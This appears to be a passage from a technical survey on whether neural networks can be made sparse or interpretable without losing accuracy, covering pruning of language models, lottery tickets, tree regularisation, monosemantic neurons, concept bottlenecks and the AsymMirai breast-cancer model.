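| Method | Cost of each candidate | Where it searches | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many seeds | A full training run | Solutions that ordinary training reaches | The property is rare among such solutions |
| Penalty or constraint | Usually a full training run | Wherever the combined gradient leads | Little, since training may have stopped too early or in the wrong place |
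| Flat directions | A short period of training per step | A region connected to one trained network | Little about other regions |
| Dropout | One measurement of the loss | Close to one trained network | Very little about networks further away |
| Ellipsoid | Seconds, after a few minutes of preparation | All good last layers, with the other layers fixed | Probably no solution with these features |

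Comparing many candidates also risks picking one that was only lucky. If the true values and the measurement errors are both normally distributed, the share of the variance due to error equals the share of the winner's apparent lead due to luck. In Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks, this share was about 95%, so the best of 100 would appear 0.37 points better than average but would really be only about 0.02 points better. On pixelated images, the differences between seeds were much larger than the likely measurement error, so most of the winner's lead would be real.

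An engineer can correct for luck by choosing the network on one set of held-out data and measuring it on another. This doesn't help if the measure poorly reflects the wanted property. Penalties are especially prone to this problem because gradient descent will lower them in whatever way is easiest. For this reason, Sheppard and colleagues had to rescale the neurons' responses.

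## Can a sparse solution be chosen without losing accuracy?

Sparsity is a good test case because it is the easiest secondary criterion to measure, by counting the weights that are exactly zero. If engineers can't get sparsity without losing accuracy, they have less reason to expect to get harder-to-define properties without losing it.

### Pruning and retraining

The usual way to get a sparse network is to train an ordinary one and then prune it, meaning delete some of its weights. Magnitude pruning deletes the weights closest to zero, on the assumption that they matter least. This still lowers accuracy, so engineers retrain the remaining weights while holding the deleted ones at zero.

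In the two-weight network, gradient descent from zero ends at (0.4, 0.8). Deleting the smaller weight leaves (0, 0.8) and raises the loss to 0.16. Retraining then moves b to 1 and returns the loss to zero, so pruning followed by retraining reaches a sparse solution, unlike gradient descent from zero alone.

In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) applied these steps to two image networks trained on ImageNet. Without reducing either network's accuracy, they set about 89% of AlexNet's weights to zero, leaving 6.7 million of 61 million, and about 93% of VGG-16's, leaving 10.3 million of 138 million.

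A weight's size is an imperfect guide to its importance. At another perfect solution, (0.9, 0.55), deleting the smaller weight, b, raises the loss to 1.21, but deleting the larger weight, a, raises it only to 0.81, because the network doubles the effect of b. A better score for each weight w is ½hw², where h is the curvature of the loss in that weight's direction. Here h is 2 for a and 8 for b, so the scores are 0.81 and 1.21, which exactly match the increases in loss. In a deep network the score is only an approximation, and it doesn't account for how well the other weights could compensate after retraining.

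### Penalties on the number of weights

Pruning is an indirect way to minimise the loss using at most k nonzero weights. Gradient descent can't solve this problem directly because the number of nonzero weights changes in whole steps, and a large network has too many possible selections of k weights to try them all.

The common substitute is the penalty from the first section, the sum of the weights' absolute values. But this sum depends on how large the weights are as well as how many are nonzero. It is 1.2 for (0.4, 0.8) and 2 for (2, 0), so minimizing it favors the first solution, even though the second has fewer nonzero weights.

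In practice the penalty also often fails to produce exact zeros. Its slope is the same however close a weight is to zero, so it keeps moving the weight by the same amount. With steps of 0.01, a weight at 0.004 jumps to −0.006 and back repeatedly. Cybiński, van Zwol and colleagues (2026), in *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter*, analyse this for a similar penalty on the outputs of parts of a network. With Adam, a stronger penalty hardly helps, because Adam cancels out the size of the gradient. Lowering the learning rate during training helps because it shrinks the jumps. The unwanted values then become much smaller than the useful ones, and the engineer can safely treat them as zero.

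### How sparse can a language model be?

Researchers usually report a language model's loss as perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 5 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, pruned LLaMA-2-7B, an open language model with 7 billion weights. One of the methods they tested was SparseGPT, which prunes the whole model at once and adjusts the remaining weights using a small sample of text. They also tried SparseGPT followed by retraining on 524 million tokens. Their own method trains on the same number of tokens but deletes the weights in 50 steps during the first half of training, using the curvature score. If the final sparsity is S, the sparsity after a fraction t of the pruning period is

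S(1 − (1 − t)³).

With a 90% sparsity target, the model is already 79% sparse halfway through this period, and the later deletions are smaller. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text, where the unpruned model scores 5.47.

| Sparsity | SparseGPT alone | SparseGPT, then retraining | Gradual pruning with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 26.02 | 7.74 | 7.52 |
| 90% | 1,514 | 13.41 | 11.60 |
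| 95% | 5,619 | 18.75 | 13.48 |
| 99% | No valid result | 35.53 | 19.67 |

Retraining makes the largest difference, and gradual pruning matters more as sparsity rises. But even the best model at 70% sparsity is worse than the original. Its loss, calculated from perplexity, is 0.32 higher, whereas the OLMo-2 models in the first section differed noticeably in ability when their losses differed by only 0.012.

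Pruning damages reasoning much more than one would expect from perplexity. Jang and colleagues also pruned Qwen3-8B-Base, which solves 87.6% of the problems in GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. At 70% sparsity, its perplexity rose from 6.93 to 9.00, but it solved only 28.1% of the problems. At 90% sparsity, it solved 2.4%. In one problem, a worker earns $10 an hour for 40 hours and $12 an hour for five hours of overtime. The 70% sparse model worked out the overtime rate correctly, but added $12 to the $400 of regular pay without first multiplying the $12 by five. Jang and colleagues suggest that further training aimed at reasoning might recover some of this ability, but did not test this.

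At low sparsity, a network may lose no accuracy. In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* (2026), two reasoning models with 10% or 20% of their weights deleted mostly matched or exceeded the unpruned models on four sets of problems. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes one-step pruning as robust up to 50% or 60% sparsity. *Efficient Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models with Statistical Correction* (2026) reports that simple methods deteriorate quickly beyond 60%.

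*LEAP* (2026) learns which weights to delete by training on the language-modelling loss. At 50% and 60% sparsity, it scored on average 2.6 percentage points higher than the best of the older methods it was compared with, so those methods must have been losing some accuracy that a better choice of weights could preserve.

### Model size and training length

Larger models, which may have more weights to spare, seem to lose less accuracy at moderate sparsity, but there is no sign that they can be made extremely sparse without losing accuracy. Randrianantenaina and colleagues gradually pruned two sizes of LLaMA-2 and measured average accuracy on seven standard tests. At 70% sparsity, the 7-billion-weight model lost 11.0 percentage points and the 13-billion-weight model lost 7.1. At 90%, both lost 21.4 points. Jang and colleagues found that at 99% sparsity the larger model had the higher (worse)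 perplexity, 22.07 compared with 19.67, though they had trained it with a lower learning rate.

Longer retraining also makes the loss of accuracy smaller. At 70% sparsity, Jang and colleagues' method reached a perplexity of 12.58 with 67 million tokens and 7.52 with 524 million. Part of this improvement may come from the more varied text used in the longer run.

An engineer can also prune during the original training. Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *The Journey Matters*, compared 80 schedules for doing this and got near-optimal results by spending the first 25% of the computation on the dense network, the next 50% on gradual pruning and the last 25% on the fixed sparse network. They then looked for a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and training data. The standard law for dense language models is

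L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and researchers estimate the other constants from experiments. Jin and colleagues found that it also works for sparse models if N is the average number of active weights over the course of training. For models with 58 to 468 million weights and sparsity up to 80%, its predictions were wrong by 0.016 on average.

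Suppose a network starts with 100 million weights and ends with 20 million. Under Jin and colleagues' schedule, it has about 40 million on average, so it should match a dense network of 40 million weights trained on the same text. They call this twofold compression without loss. This is correct for that comparison, but by the same law, a dense network that kept all 100 million weights would have a lower loss. Pruning during training yields a smaller final network for the same amount of computation. This result doesn't show that 80% of the weights in a fully trained network are unnecessary.

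Other scaling laws describe how large a network should be for a fixed number of nonzero weights. With 100 million nonzero weights, a 50% sparse network has 200 million positions where they could go, and a 90% sparse network has a billion. *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models* (Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues, 2023) found that the best sparsity for a given number of nonzero weights increases with the amount of training data.

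Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Is Scarce*, studied training when fresh text runs out and the model has to reread the same text. They kept sparsity constant but regularly replaced the smallest weights with new ones at random positions. Loss was lowest at about 50% sparsity, and the gains faded at extreme sparsity, probably because there was too little data to make use of so many positions. The sparse models also benefited more from repetition. By the paper's fitted formula, 16 passes through a text are equivalent to about 5.3 passes' worth of fresh text for a dense model and 7.1 for a 50% sparse one. Sparsity improved the loss compared with a dense model that has the same number of nonzero weights, but the comparison was not with a dense model that uses every position.

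Jang and colleagues made a similar comparison after pruning OPT-1.3B, which has 1.3 billion weights, to about the size of the dense OPT-125M. The pruned model had a lower perplexity than the small dense model, 25.23 compared with 27.60. For a given number of weights, it can therefore be better to prune a large network than to train a small one, though the advantage was modest.

### Does a better sparse solution exist?

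Every result above comes from a particular search, so it gives only an upper bound on the loss of the best sparse network. These bounds have fallen quickly. For LLaMA-2-7B at 90% sparsity, SparseGPT reached a perplexity of 1,514, a method called ELSA reached 27 in early 2026, and Jang and colleagues reached 11.6 later that year. Jang and colleagues conclude that the apparent sparsity limit of about 70% came from the methods rather than from the models. They have shown that much better sparse networks exist than earlier methods found, but not that any of them matches the original loss. The dimension count from the previous section doesn't show this either, because a language model usually trains on more tokens than it has weights.

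For image networks, there is clearer evidence that good sparse solutions exist but training fails to find them. Sparse networks are hard to train from scratch, even when pruning has shown that the same arrangement of weights can work well.

A small example shows one way this can happen. A network that computes 3 ReLU(2x) + 4 ReLU(−x) needs at least one neuron with a positive incoming weight and one with a negative incoming weight. Suppose training uses one positive and one negative input and starts from small weights, with positive outgoing weights and random signs for the incoming ones. In a two-neuron network, both incoming weights start with the same sign half the time. One of the inputs then activates neither neuron, so it produces no gradient and the network never learns to fit it. In a ten-neuron network, all the signs agree in only one of 512 starts on average. An engineer can train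 the ten-neuron network, delete all but one neuron of each sign, and retrain to get a two-neuron network with no error.

### Lottery tickets

Frankle and Carbin asked in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018) whether a sparse network could train successfully if it had the right starting weights. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a dense network from random weights.
2. Delete the smallest of its remaining weights. The record of which weights stay is called a mask.
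3. Reset the surviving weights to the values they had before training.
4. Train again with the mask, and repeat from step 2 until the network is sparse enough.

Deleting a fifth of the remaining weights in each round leaves 11% after ten rounds. The resulting sparse networks reached about the same accuracy as the original in about the same number of training steps. Frankle and Carbin compared them to winning lottery tickets because each was a small part of the dense network that had lucky starting weights.

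In larger networks, resetting the surviving weights to their original random values doesn't work. The engineer has to rewind them to their values from shortly after training began. Frankle and colleagues connected this to linear mode connectivity. Sparse networks reached full accuracy only if they started from a point late enough in training that runs with different orders of examples ended at solutions joined by a straight path along which error stayed low.

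A lottery ticket is therefore good evidence that a sparse solution exists and that training can reach it from a known starting point. Finding a sparse solution this way takes a lot of compute, because the engineer must first train the dense network, usually several times. *Sparse Training from Random Initialization* (Adnan, Jain et al., 2025) reports that later work found lottery tickets mostly relearn the pruned solution they came from.

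### Why sparse training gets stuck

Evci, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019), in *The Difficulty of Training Sparse Neural Networks*, studied the loss landscape to see why sparse networks are hard to train. ResNet-50s that were sparse from the start of training on ImageNet reached much worse solutions than pruning finds. Yet the loss fell all the way along the straight line from the starting weights to a good sparse solution, a path the optimiser didn't take.

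From a bad solution where training had ended, researchers could find no downhill path to the good one while the deleted weights stayed at zero. When they let those weights vary, they consistently found a path. This resembles the earlier example in which a third neuron removed the barrier between two copies of a network. Extra weights can help in reaching a solution that works without them. Failing to find a sparse downhill path doesn't prove that none exists, but the contrast suggests why it helps to start with a dense network and prune it gradually.

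The mask might also not line up with the network's neurons. A mask from one network normally works badly with new random weights, and Adnan and colleagues suspected that this was because the neurons end up in a different order. They trained two dense networks, A and B, from different random weights and pruned A to get a mask. They matched A's neurons to B's by their responses to data and reordered the mask to match. Then they rewound B to an early point in training and trained it with the reordered mask. The table gives test accuracy at 90% sparsity for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-20 four times as wide as usual on CIFAR-100.

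| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 92.8% | 78.4% |
| Lottery ticket, with rewinding | 91.2% | 75.4% |
| Reordered mask, new starting weights | 89.4% | 72.5% |
| Original mask, new starting weights | 88.7% | 71.1% |

Reordering the neurons helped, so their order explains part of the problem. It helped more in wider networks, where the matching is more accurate. On ImageNet, a considerable gap to the lottery ticket remained, perhaps because the matching was poor. The method also failed without rewinding, and it requires two dense training runs, so it doesn't reduce the compute needed for sparse training.

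All the sparse networks in the table are less accurate than the dense ones. A ResNet-20 is much smaller than AlexNet, so it probably has far fewer weights that can be removed without losing accuracy.

The new starting weights led to different solutions. On CIFAR-10, separately trained networks with reordered masks disagreed on 10.7% of test images, while repeated runs of the same lottery ticket disagreed on 3.5%. Much of what a network computes therefore depends on more than its mask.

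### Sparsity as a choice among equivalent solutions

Cybiński and colleagues used a sparsity penalty to choose a simple solution from many equally accurate ones. Their network, TetrisCNN, takes images of atoms in a grid, with each atom in one of two states, and classifies each image as coming from before or after a change in the atoms' collective behaviour. Each of its five parallel branches examines a small pattern, such as a single atom or two neighbours, and outputs one number. A small ordinary network then classifies the image using these five numbers.

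The penalty is the sum of the branches' absolute outputs, with a higher rate for larger patterns. A branch stays active only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh its penalty. Without a strong penalty, networks reached nearly the same accuracy with many different combinations of branches. On average over ten random starts, the larger branches switched off as Cybiński and colleagues increased the penalty, while accuracy stayed almost constant.

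In the first of two experiments, only the single-atom branch remained. The network then reduced to one rule that compares the average state of the atoms with a threshold of 0.387. This rule classified 99.1% of held-out images correctly. In the second experiment, three branches remained and accuracy was 93.5%. The same three remained across a wide range of penalty strengths.

This is unusually direct evidence that a penalty can select a simpler solution with almost no loss of accuracy. The conditions were favourable, because there were only five candidates and several of them carried overlapping information. When Cybiński and colleagues gave the network larger patterns in the second experiment, switching off a four-by-four branch lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The penalty also acts only on a few branches, not on the many weights inside each branch or in the final network.

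### Speed and understanding

A network with 90% of its weights at zero needs only a tenth of the multiplications, but it won't necessarily run ten times as fast. Graphics processors multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, and they can't skip a block whose zeros are scattered among other weights. Jin and colleagues had to carry out the multiplications by zero, so they couldn't demonstrate any reduction in computation.

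Special software can recover part of the benefit. With it, Jang and colleagues' 95% sparse LLaMA-2-7B produced text 3.2 times as fast as the dense model on a consumer graphics card and used 2.2 gigabytes of memory instead of 13.6. This is more than a twentieth of the original memory (0.7 gigabytes) because the software also has to store the position of each remaining weight. The alternative is a regular pattern, such as two zeros in every group of four weights, which many processors support directly. According to *LEAP*, such patterns reduce accuracy considerably more than freely placed zeros do.

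Sparsity doesn't make a network understandable either. At 95% sparsity, a model with 7 billion weights still has 350 million nonzero ones, and knowing how many there are doesn't explain what any of them does. TetrisCNN is readable because its designers made each branch correspond to a quantity that physicists already use, and the penalty kept the number of branches small. Researchers have also trained language models with very few nonzero weights to make their circuits easier to trace, but they had to test separately whether people could follow those circuits.

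A rule that people can read may still not be the one they hoped for. In the first TetrisCNN experiment, the physicists could see that the network had detected the atoms leaving their initial state rather than the later transition to an alternating pattern. The penalty had selected the simplest rule for the given labels, and recognising what that rule meant required knowledge of the physics.

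## Can small networks be made interpretable without losing accuracy?

Anyone can count a network's zero weights, but interpretability has no single measure. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, assess even simple models in three different ways, depending on whether they weigh features, follow rules or compare a case with known examples. Researchers who want an interpretable network therefore use stand-ins:

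- the size of a decision tree that gives nearly the same answers as the network
- the share of neurons that respond to only one recognisable feature
- whether the answer depends only on concepts that people have named, such as the shape of a bird's beak
- how modular the network is, meaning how far separate groups of neurons do separate jobs.

A network can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, every neuron might respond to a single feature, while the output combines hundreds of features in a way that no small decision tree can approximate.

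### Networks that a small tree can imitate

In *Beyond Sparsity*, Wu and colleagues used a penalty called tree regularisation to look among similarly accurate optima for one whose predictions a person could work out by hand. They calculate it in three steps:

1. Run the network on a set of training inputs and record its yes-or-no predictions.
2. Train a decision tree to reproduce those predictions, whether or not they are correct.
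3. Count the questions that the tree asks about each input, and take the average.

If the tree decides 60% of cases after one question and the other 40% after two, the average path length is 1.4. Wu and colleagues preferred this measure to the total number of questions in the tree, because a tree can be easy to use for most cases even if a few unusual ones need long branches.

Like the number of nonzero weights, the path length changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't reduce it directly. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a small surrogate network to estimate the path length from the main network's weights. The estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can reduce it. They trained the surrogate on the main network's recent weights, random weights and weights from other runs, with each set paired with the path length of its actual tree.

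They tested the penalty on recurrent networks for medicine and speech. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table shows how much higher the AUC was with this penalty than with penalties on the weights' squares or absolute values, at the same average path length of the trees.

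| Task | Data | Average path length | Gain in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes of sepsis in intensive care | 11,786 patients | 2 to 10 | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| Low count of CD4 immune cells in HIV | 53,236 patients | 10 to 15 | 0.03 to 0.15 |
| Difficulty taking HIV drugs as prescribed | The same patients | 19 to 25 | 0.03 to 0.05 |
| Consonants such as "b" and "g" in speech | 630 speakers | 20 to 30 | 0.05 to 0.10 |

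These are gains in accuracy at equal simplicity. Testing whether simplicity reduces accuracy would require comparing the simple networks with the best unrestricted network, and on at least one task it seems to have done so. A network needed an average path length of 60 to predict which patients needed a ventilator with an AUC of 0.88. Combining it with a simple statistical model that sorts each hour of a patient's stay into one of a few states reduced this length to 28. Both lengths are above 25, the most that Wu and colleagues describe as small enough to work through by hand.

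The tree also only approximates the network. Depending on the task, the two gave the same answer on 81% to 93% of test examples. Any accuracy advantage the network has over its tree must come from the examples on which they disagree, which the tree doesn't explain.

An expert on sepsis found the ventilator tree sensible because it used measures of breathing. The tree for deaths in hospital was stranger, predicting high mortality for some young patients with no organ failure and low mortality for some who had it. A doctor would want to know about such a pattern, but the network and tree agreed least on this outcome, so the pattern may come partly from the tree rather than the network.

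### A separate tree for each kind of case

*Beyond Sparsity* reported that trees were stable under a strong penalty, with seven of ten runs on artificial data giving exactly the same tree. But in *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) found that repeated runs of the same method often reached different minima, and that the surrogate's accuracy was very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. When the surrogates had too few examples to learn from, the penalty had practically no effect on the networks.

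They also argued that one tree for all cases can be too restrictive. Doctors in intensive care don't expect the same rules to apply to mildly and severely ill patients, so it may be enough for a network to be simple within each group.

Penalising the sum of the groups' path lengths can fail to make a network easier to understand where it matters. Suppose one group has a path length of 2 and another has 8. Giving everyone in the first group the same answer reduces the sum from 10 to 8, but the second group's tree is as complicated as before and the first group's predictions are now useless. Wu and colleagues saw this happen. Penalising only the most complex group solved the problem but made training take about nine times as long, because two groups alternately grew more complex. Wu and colleagues settled on penalising the few most complex groups at once.

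The table gives results for an artificial task with 250 noisy training points. Path lengths are averages over five regions.

| Penalty | Test accuracy | Average path length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 17.9 |
| One tree for all cases | 84.5% | 6.3 |
| Sum over regions | 91.7% | 10.1 |
| Few most complex regions | 93.1% | 8.2 |

Here the simpler networks were more accurate, because the true rule was simple within each region and the unpenalised network had fitted the noise. On four public tabular datasets, the regional penalties also gave the highest test accuracy, and unpenalised networks again overfitted. These results fit the earlier argument about noisy tabular data, but are weaker evidence about tasks with plentiful, clean data.

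Tree regularisation is also hard to extend to large networks. The surrogate takes every weight of the main network as an input, and Wu and colleagues used it on networks with up to hundreds of neurons. The method needs inputs that are meaningful to people, which single pixels are not. Later researchers have applied it to similar kinds of data. For example, *An Interpretable Power System Transient Stability Assessment Method with Expert Guiding Neural-Regression-Tree* (2024) uses it to narrow the performance gap between a network that assesses power-grid stability and the tree that explains it.

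### Neurons that respond to one feature

A decision tree describes what a network does from the outside, while other researchers try to make its internal workings readable. A monosemantic neuron responds to one recognisable feature of the input, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones, such as dogs and aeroplanes.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is that a network has more useful features to represent than neurons, so some neurons must represent several features. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) proposes that training gives capacity to whichever feature reduces the loss most, and that features share neurons when extra capacity for any of them would reduce the loss equally. If this were the only cause, making neurons monosemantic would require adding neurons or accepting a higher loss.

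Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, found that some small networks could be made more interpretable without losing accuracy. Their artificial data had 512 features. Each was present in one example in 64 on average, with a random strength between 0 and 1. A fixed random matrix compressed these strengths into 64 numbers, and a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons had to recover the original strengths. To measure interpretability, they turned on one feature at a time and divided each neuron's largest response by the sum of its responses to all the features. They called a neuron monosemantic if this ratio was above 0.999.

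Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss but differed greatly in how many features their neurons responded to. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each and five had two. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to most of the features. Raising the learning rate therefore led training to a different minimum, where the network was more monosemantic and the loss was no higher.

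The monosemantic neurons had negative biases. A bias is a constant that a neuron adds to its weighted sum before applying ReLU. Because the 512 features share 64 inputs, a neuron meant for one feature also picks up interference from others. Suppose its sum is 0.9 when its own feature is fully present and 0.3 when there is only interference. With a bias of −0.4, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so the neuron responds only to its own feature. The output is also 0 when that feature is weak, but this is reasonable because a weak signal is more likely to be interference.

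Jermyn and colleagues therefore started all the biases near −1. At first no neuron was active, so there was no gradient and the network couldn't learn. A slight weight decay on the biases moved them towards zero until some neurons became active and learning began. They turned the decay off for the second half of training, so the final network was a minimum of the ordinary loss, with no penalty. This produced highly monosemantic networks even at low learning rates. A penalty on the neurons' activity worked about as well, but harmed performance if it was too strong.

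The cost in loss depended on the number of neurons.

| Hidden neurons | Loss with negative starting biases, compared with ordinary ones |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | The same |
| 256 to 512 | Slightly higher |
| More than 512 | Lower |

The clearest benefit came when neurons outnumbered features, but extra neurons need more computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the computation by removing connections at random, but this raised the loss considerably.

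Even the most monosemantic networks kept some polysemantic neurons: 65 in networks with 64 inputs, and 33 in networks with 32. Jermyn and colleagues worked out that these neurons, as a group, raise each output slightly in proportion to its feature's strength, which accounts for the chance that a weak signal is real. People can therefore sometimes understand a group of neurons even when they can't interpret each one separately. But the researchers could not work out the algorithm in networks where most neurons were polysemantic.

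The method is fragile. On a harder task, negative starting biases worked reliably only with a high learning rate or slower decay. Monosemantic neurons also became rare when examples contained too many features, and almost disappeared when the average number of features present was twice the number of inputs. The researchers could list every feature because they had created them. Nobody has such a list for a network trained on photographs or text, so the ratio can't be calculated there.

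It may also be difficult to turn a polysemantic network into a monosemantic one after training. Jermyn and colleagues weakly believed that no path of equal loss connects the two, because the number of monosemantic neurons mostly stopped changing once the loss levelled off. But that number could also stop changing if such a path existed, so this is not strong evidence against one.

### Neurons that mix features by accident

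Polysemantic neurons can arise from a shortage of neurons, but *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) showed that they can also arise by chance when there are enough neurons for every feature.

At the start of training, each neuron's random weights make it respond slightly more to some features than to others. If training also favours sparse activity, the neuron that responds most to a feature tends to become the only one that represents it. Sometimes the same neuron starts out responding most to two unrelated features and ends up representing both.

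With n features and m neurons, any two features start on the same neuron with probability 1/m, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features. In a simple version of the model, about half of these collisions last, because two features can share a neuron without interfering if their weights have opposite signs. That leaves about n²/4m polysemantic neurons. With 256 features, about 64 neurons are polysemantic in a layer of 256, and about four still are in a layer of 4,096.

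Accidental mixing of features in one neuron should be avoidable without losing accuracy, since a network with a separate neuron for each feature exists and would do the task at least as well. Training from a different initialization might reach it. But in the simple model, only one feature is present at a time, so sharing a neuron doesn't raise the loss. If two features often appeared together, sharing would raise it, and training would be more likely to separate them. Lecomte and colleagues call for measurements of the tradeoff between performance and polysemanticity in networks trained on real tasks.

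*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a neuron's mixed responses do not show what caused them. An engineer who finds a polysemantic neuron therefore can't tell from its responses alone whether the network needs more neurons or only different initial weights.

Some measures also count neurons as polysemantic too readily. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) selected the 30% of neurons in GPT-2 that were most active for each class of text, and counted a neuron as polysemantic if it was selected for more than one class. The groups for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60%. Random groups of this size would overlap by 30%, and a neuron that detected only discussion of films could belong to both. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies a similar problem with words that have several meanings. A neuron that responds to both river banks and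 savings banks may be detecting only the word "bank".

### Named concepts

An engineer can specify recognisable features in advance rather than hope that neurons will correspond to them. A concept bottleneck network first predicts a list of human-named concepts, then calculates its answer from those predictions alone. To identify a bird, it might predict the wing colour and beak shape, then choose the species that fits. If it gets the beak shape wrong, a user can correct that concept and see how the answer changes.

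This can reduce accuracy if the list is incomplete, because the network cannot distinguish two species that have the same values for every listed concept, however well it is trained. With a complete list, the restriction need not reduce accuracy, but someone has to write the list and usually has to label many training images with the concepts.

A network can also bypass the restriction if its scores carry information that none of the named features describe, which researchers call leakage. Suppose two species both have red wings, and the network gives "red wings" a score of 0.90 for one and 0.95 for the other. Both scores correctly describe the wings, but the final layer can use the difference to tell the species apart. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 prevents leakage in this example, but the network then loses the extra information and may become less accurate.

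### A readable model of breast cancer risk

Mirai, a leading network, predicts a patient's risk of breast cancer over the next five years from mammograms (breast X-rays). It passes the images through a convolutional network and then a transformer, and its reasoning is hard to follow. In *AsymMirai*, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) built a network whose answer depends only on the difference between a patient's left and right breasts, and compared it with Mirai.

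They first found that Mirai depends heavily on asymmetry between the breasts. When they replaced the image of one breast with a mirror image of the other, Mirai consistently predicted low risk, even for patients with visible abnormalities.

AsymMirai keeps Mirai's convolutional part but replaces the transformer with a simple comparison of the left and right breasts. It measures how much they differ at each location, takes the largest difference in each of two standard views, and averages the two. The user can see on the mammogram which location produced the score. The table compares the two networks on the same patients.

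| Years ahead | Patients | AUC of AsymMirai | AUC of Mirai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,314 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 8,408 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 5,419 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

All three differences in performance are statistically significant and not negligible, though Donnelly and colleagues describe the performance as similar and note that the confidence intervals overlap. Guessing would score 0.5, so at five years AsymMirai loses about a quarter of Mirai's advantage over guessing. The loss was also larger for African American patients (0.07) than for white patients (0.04). In his dissertation, *Many Near-Optimal Interpretable Models for High-Stakes Machine Learning Deployment and Discovery* (2026), Donnelly calls AsymMirai's performance "near state-of-the-art", which seems a fairer description.

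AsymMirai's lower accuracy doesn't show that every interpretable network would be less accurate than Mirai. AsymMirai is only one design, and it reuses image features trained for a different network.

AsymMirai is less accurate than Mirai, but users can recognise some of its mistakes. In one patient with implants, the marked location showed that the apparent asymmetry came from an implant missing from one of the images. In another patient, it showed that a breast had been poorly positioned. Mirai also overestimated the second patient's risk, but it outputs only a score, so a doctor would have had no warning of the error.

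AsymMirai is still only partly interpretable. The user can see where the breasts differ, but not which tissue properties the convolutional part compares. AsymMirai also does not fully explain Mirai. The correlation between the two networks' scores is about 0.7, so asymmetry as AsymMirai measures it accounts for about half of the variation in Mirai's scores.

Later researchers have used the finding about asymmetry but kept more complex models. *VMRA-MaR* (2025) adds asymmetry to a larger network that tracks changes across several years of mammograms. *Mammo-FM* (2025) builds new versions of both Mirai and AsymMirai on a newer image network. *Revealing Mammographic Phenotypes in Deep Learning Breast Cancer Risk Models* (2026) still describes existing risk models as often black boxes, and tries to explain Mirai after training.

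### Can a network score well without being easier to understand?

Each stand-in for interpretability misses something, so a network can score well on it, through training or by chance, without being interpretable. The ratio that Jermyn and colleagues used, for example, tests one feature at a time. A neuron with a bias of −1 and weights of 1.5, 0.6 and 0.6 for features A, B and C responds to A alone but not to B or C alone, so it gets a perfect score. But it also responds when B and C appear together, because 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, so the label "the neuron for A" would be wrong for those inputs.

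Equally accurate networks can also give misleading explanations of their predictions. A good score on any of these measures is therefore a reason to examine a network further, but it can't replace checking whether people understand it.

A direct check would give people the explanation and ask them to predict the network's output on new inputs or find its mistakes. For tree regularisation, Wu and colleagues instead asked specialist doctors for their opinions. One doctor preferred the penalised network's tree to a tree trained directly on the data because it contained more genetic information about the virus. This shows that he found the tree useful, but not that he could predict the network's answers. The earlier experiment with prototype networks was a better test because people had to use what they saw to remove a known fault.

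## Can language models be made interpretable without losing capability?

Language models are too large for most of the methods in the previous section, so researchers have instead changed the architecture or the training rule to make part of the model easier to interpret.

Whether an interpretable language model is as good as an ordinary one depends on whether the comparison matches their loss or their compute. Two models with the same loss predict text equally well, but one may cost far more to train and run. Giving both models the same compute shows how much worse the interpretable one predicts. For example, if an interpretable model costs $10 million to train and only matches the loss of an ordinary model that cost $100,000, the same $10 million could have trained a much better ordinary model.

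An early attempt, the softmax linear unit (SoLU) from 2022, changed only the activation function. It multiplies each neuron's input by a fraction. The fractions in a layer add up to one, and the largest inputs get most of the total. Inputs of 4, 1 and 1 become about 3.6, 0.05 and 0.05, so a strongly active neuron suppresses the others, which discourages the model from spreading a feature over many neurons. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that SoLU increased the share of neurons that respond to a single recognisable concept without making the model worse at predicting text. But a circuit made of such neurons is still hard to read if each one has thousands of connections.

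### Transformers with very few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reduced the number of connections directly. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest-magnitude weights in each matrix to zero. A deleted weight still receives updates, so it can return. For example, if a matrix may keep two weights and holds 0.9, −0.5, 0 and 0, an update that raises the third to 0.6 brings it back and deletes the −0.5. The share of weights kept fell gradually during the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. With so few connections, a model can't spread one concept over many neurons without using connections it needs elsewhere.

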